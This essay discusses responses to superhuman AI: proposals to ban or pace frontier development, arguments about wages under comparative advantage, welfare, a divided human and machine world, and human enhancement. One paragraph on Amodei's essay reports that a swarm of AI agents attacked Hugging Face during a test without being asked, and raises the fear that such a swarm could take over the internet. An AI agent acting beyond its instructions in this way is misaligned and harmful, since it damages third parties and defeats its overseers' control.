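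Advanced chips are easier to control than ideas, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. But researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. If that continued for ten years, the same result would take about one 33,000th of the computing, and a few ordinary-looking machines might be enough. A limit on chips would therefore soon become ineffective without a limit on research.

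A permanent ban could also require extensive surveillance. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes a future in which a global police state prevents anyone from building superintelligence. A treaty wouldn't need to go that far while dangerous AI still requires a huge data center, but pressure for closer monitoring would grow as the necessary hardware shrank.

In the US Congress, Sanders and Casar's bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would permanently ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity. Development of other advanced AI would pause until a new federal agency had rules in place. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill would also make it US policy to seek international agreements, without which the ban would bind only Americans.

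In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. It was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). President Trump, who could veto it, had just told the United Nations that "we will only encourage superintelligence", Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports.

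A halt would still allow milder forms of bonding. Speech implants would stay legal, and a country could let its citizens enhance their brains, which Yudkowsky and Soares favor. But the bill's definition would probably cover an exocortex whose hardware could outthink a person on its own, which would rule out bonding with superhuman AI.

### Building it more slowly

Slowing down has much wider support. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to back international work on the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. The signatories said that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

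The signatories wanted a way to slow automated AI research, but weren't asking anyone to use it yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes their disagreements. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to reacting in a panic. Sutskever said pacing would work only if countries did it together, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

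Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in September, giving two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had begun to speed up AI research, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during a test that summer without being asked to. He feared that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two of alignment work could now greatly reduce the risk.

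He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with employee-level access, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then try to reach agreements with authoritarian countries. Altman agreed about pacing and promised to admit evaluators as well. Musk replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that neither man endorsed the whole plan and that companies were still investing heavily in more capable AI.

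Even so, the replies make it harder to present merging as inevitable. Altman wrote in 2017 that the process probably could not be stopped, but in a July 2026 interview he said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Two of the best-known advocates of merging now accept, at least in public, that people can influence how fast superhuman AI arrives.

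Governments have been less receptive. Trump rejected a slowdown. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which saw Amodei's plan as an attempt to curb China's AI and preserve American dominance.

On November 30, 2026, Amodei published a more detailed proposal for a US law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* lists its main parts, including mandatory testing and the power to block dangerous models. After training a much more capable model, a company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary 14-day wait and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly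 because authoritarian states might get there first.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds the 14 days almost laughable. He compares the industry to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, who needs to stop the car, not just slow down. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that Anthropic's models would go through six more generations between the start of runaway self-improvement and a critical level of ability. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days, while six waits of the length Amodei wants in law would add up to between 12 and 18 months, near the lower end of the year or two he hopes to gain. The true delay would probably be shorter, since researchers could keep working with older models during each wait.

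Others doubt that a year or two would be enough. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead over China, and so would need an international agreement. His group, AI Futures, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, and to resume slowly only if negotiations fail.

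A slowdown also raises the question of who would enforce it. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race he wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), the policy lawyer Charlie Bullock said that Anthropic's lobbyists had so far supported only one federal bill, which contained none of the sensible measures in Amodei's essay. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that even the promise about evaluators has been only partly kept, because companies have been reluctant to expose their trade secrets.

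A single company could also stop first and see who follows. The writer Scott Alexander (2026) opposes this in *Against SURA*, arguing that if a careful company stops while the race continues, it loses the lead it could have used for alignment research just before superintelligence arrives. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that the company could promise to resume training if nobody joined it, and could meanwhile move its researchers to alignment. The company would lose much less by pausing on those terms, though rivals might wait for the pause to end.

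For bonding, the length of the delay matters most. If Neuralink's trials kept growing at their recent rate, about 300 people would have its implant by the end of 2029 and about 1,400 two years later. Amodei's extra year or two would therefore do almost nothing to get implants to the public in time, though it would help alignment a lot. Alexander's preferred plan, a worldwide pause that he hopes would last decades, might allow enough time.

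### Outpaced but still employed

People might fall behind AI and still have work. David Ricardo showed two centuries ago that a country can gain from trade even if its partner is better at making everything. The economist and blogger Noah Smith applied this to AI in 2024. He argued that a machine can't do two jobs at once, so it should do the job where its advantage is greatest and leave the rest to people.

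Suppose an hour of computer time costs $500, because drug companies will pay that much for it, and in that hour an AI can do ten hours of an accountant's work. Using the AI for accounts then costs $50 for each hour of human work it replaces. The accountant can find work at anything less, although the machine is ten times faster. In general:

highest wage = c / k

Here c is the price of an hour of computer time and k is the number of hours of human work the AI does in that hour.

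| Price of an hour of computer time | Hours of human work it replaces | Highest hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 10 | $50 |
| $5,000 | 100 | $50 |
| $500 | 1,000 | $0.50 |
| $5 | 10 | $0.50 |

A better AI doesn't necessarily lower an accountant's wage, because companies may bid up the price of computer time as the AI becomes more useful. Her wage falls if the AI improves at accounting much faster than that price rises, or if computers become so plentiful that nobody has to choose between using them for drug research and for accounting. The second is quite likely over time, since companies can build data centers faster than anyone can train more accountants.

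Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee that a person can live on what she earns. Horses could still pull carts after trucks arrived, but their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding and stabling them. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. People would face the same problem if their wages fell below the cost of food and housing, which could rise if AI companies outbid them for land and energy. An employer might not want a person even for free if correcting her mistakes or waiting for her cost more than her work was worth.

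The argument therefore holds only if computing stays scarce, living costs stay low, and people remain easy to work with. Bonding could help a little, because an implant that doubled the accountant's output would double the most she could charge, minus the cost of any computer time it used.

### Outpaced but provided for

If people could no longer earn a living, governments could give everyone a share of what the machines produced. Alaska has done something similar with oil money since 1982, paying every resident a yearly dividend from an investment fund. In 2016, however, the governor cut the payments roughly in half to help with a budget deficit, and recipients could do little except complain or vote him out. People who depended on AI for everything would need AI that was aligned, and a political system that kept sharing the proceeds after their labor was no longer needed.

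The philosopher John Danaher argues in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) that a life without useful work need not be empty, though many people fear it would be. He thinks paid work is bad for most people and getting worse, so they should welcome its end. He worries more that machines will also take over science and other things people are proud of achieving. He compares two responses. In the Cyborg Utopia, people merge with machines to stay useful. In the Virtual Utopia, they stop trying to be useful and devote themselves to games, crafts and invented worlds, where the effort is the point. He prefers the second, partly because cyborgs might carry on with the competition and drudgery that made work unpleasant.

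Chess gives this some support. Chess.com passed 100 million members in 2022, long after engines had become better than every human player. A game keeps its purpose when a machine plays it better, just as footraces kept theirs after the motorcycle was invented.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom considers a more extreme case, in which machines make even unpaid effort unnecessary. A man might garden because he wants a beautiful garden, exercise because he wants to be healthy, and read to his daughter because it helps her learn. Those reasons disappear if a robot gardens better, a pill keeps him fit and an AI teaches her better. Bostrom thinks much would remain, including pleasure, rich experience and activities that people value for their own sake. People could also give each other purposes that no machine can fulfill, such as when the daughter wants her father to be the one who reads to her.

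The evidence from people who have lost their work is mixed. In the early 1930s, researchers studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose only large factory had closed. The villagers had far more free time but did less with it. Library loans roughly halved, even though the library had stopped charging a fee. But the villagers were also poor, and ashamed to be idle. Clemens Hetschko and colleagues found in 2014 that unemployed Germans became more satisfied with their lives when they officially became pensioners, although their days hardly changed. Much of the harm may therefore come from failing to do what society expects, and would shrink if society no longer expected anyone to work.

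This weakens the claim that a person has to merge to live well, but it doesn't answer Sutskever's objection that she is no longer a participant if her AI does everything for her. She could still choose an implant out of curiosity or to understand what the AIs had discovered. With her income secure, she could wait until other people had tested it.

### A divided world

People don't all have to make the same choice. In issue 427 of his newsletter *Import AI*, published in September 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes an essay that imagines humanity deliberately splitting. First, AI changes the economy so much that governments tax computing to fund a very generous welfare system. Brain interfaces and uploading come later. Some people then merge with machines and leave the planet, or upload themselves, while the rest stay on Earth without enhancement. Powerful machines watch over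 both groups.

In this story, people solve alignment and share the wealth before anyone merges, so they may want to merge but don't need to for protection. The essay also assumes that the machines aren't conscious. Clark doubts this, and if he is right, the people on Earth would be living off the work of beings who might have claims of their own.

Tegmark describes two divided worlds in *Life 3.0*. In his "libertarian utopia", the Earth has separate zones for machines and humans, and mixed zones that also include cyborgs and uploads. Property rights keep the peace. In his "egalitarian utopia", nobody owns property and everyone gets a guaranteed income. Both worlds depend on the stronger inhabitants respecting rules that the weaker ones could not enforce.

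The people of North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, show how a people can survive beside a much more powerful society. They live by hunting and fishing and refuse contact with outsiders. India could easily take the island but forbids anyone to approach it. However, India has little use for the island, and many other peoples lost their land once a more powerful society wanted it. An unmerged population on Earth would be safest if merged humans had somewhere better to go, which is perhaps why they go into space in the essay.

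A world divided between people who merge with machines and people who don't must protect those who refuse. It would also need rules for children. Unenhanced parents might want to raise their children unenhanced, and a child who disagreed would need a way to leave. A child of merged parents might find it harder to switch if they had given her an implant before she could object.

### Wiser people instead of faster ones

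People could also improve human intelligence to make better decisions, without trying to compete with machines. Yudkowsky and Soares support enhancement for this reason, and Alexander lists it, alongside alignment research, as something to work on during a global pause. Better thinking would help people decide, for example, whether to end the pause and which proofs of safety to believe.

Parents who use in vitro fertilization could select embryos for genes associated with intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom calculated in 2014 that choosing the best of ten embryos might eventually add about 11 IQ points. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the gain would be about two and a half points, given what geneticists knew then. Repeating the selection over several generations of cells in a laboratory might add much more, but nobody has done this in humans. Many people object to choosing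 children this way, and some fear that only the rich would do it.

The larger difficulty with genetic selection is time, since a child conceived in 2027 would finish a doctorate in about 2055. Selection is therefore slower than implants and depends even more on a long halt. Other improvements would come sooner. Adding iodine to salt prevents a common cause of intellectual disability for a few cents per person per year, and better schools or forecasting methods could improve decisions without changing anyone's brain. These are worth having even though they seem unlikely to be enough to solve alignment.

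Implants could also be part of this approach, and they would have to achieve much less. During a halt, an implant would only have to help a researcher think better than she did before, and she could take a month over a problem if she needed to.
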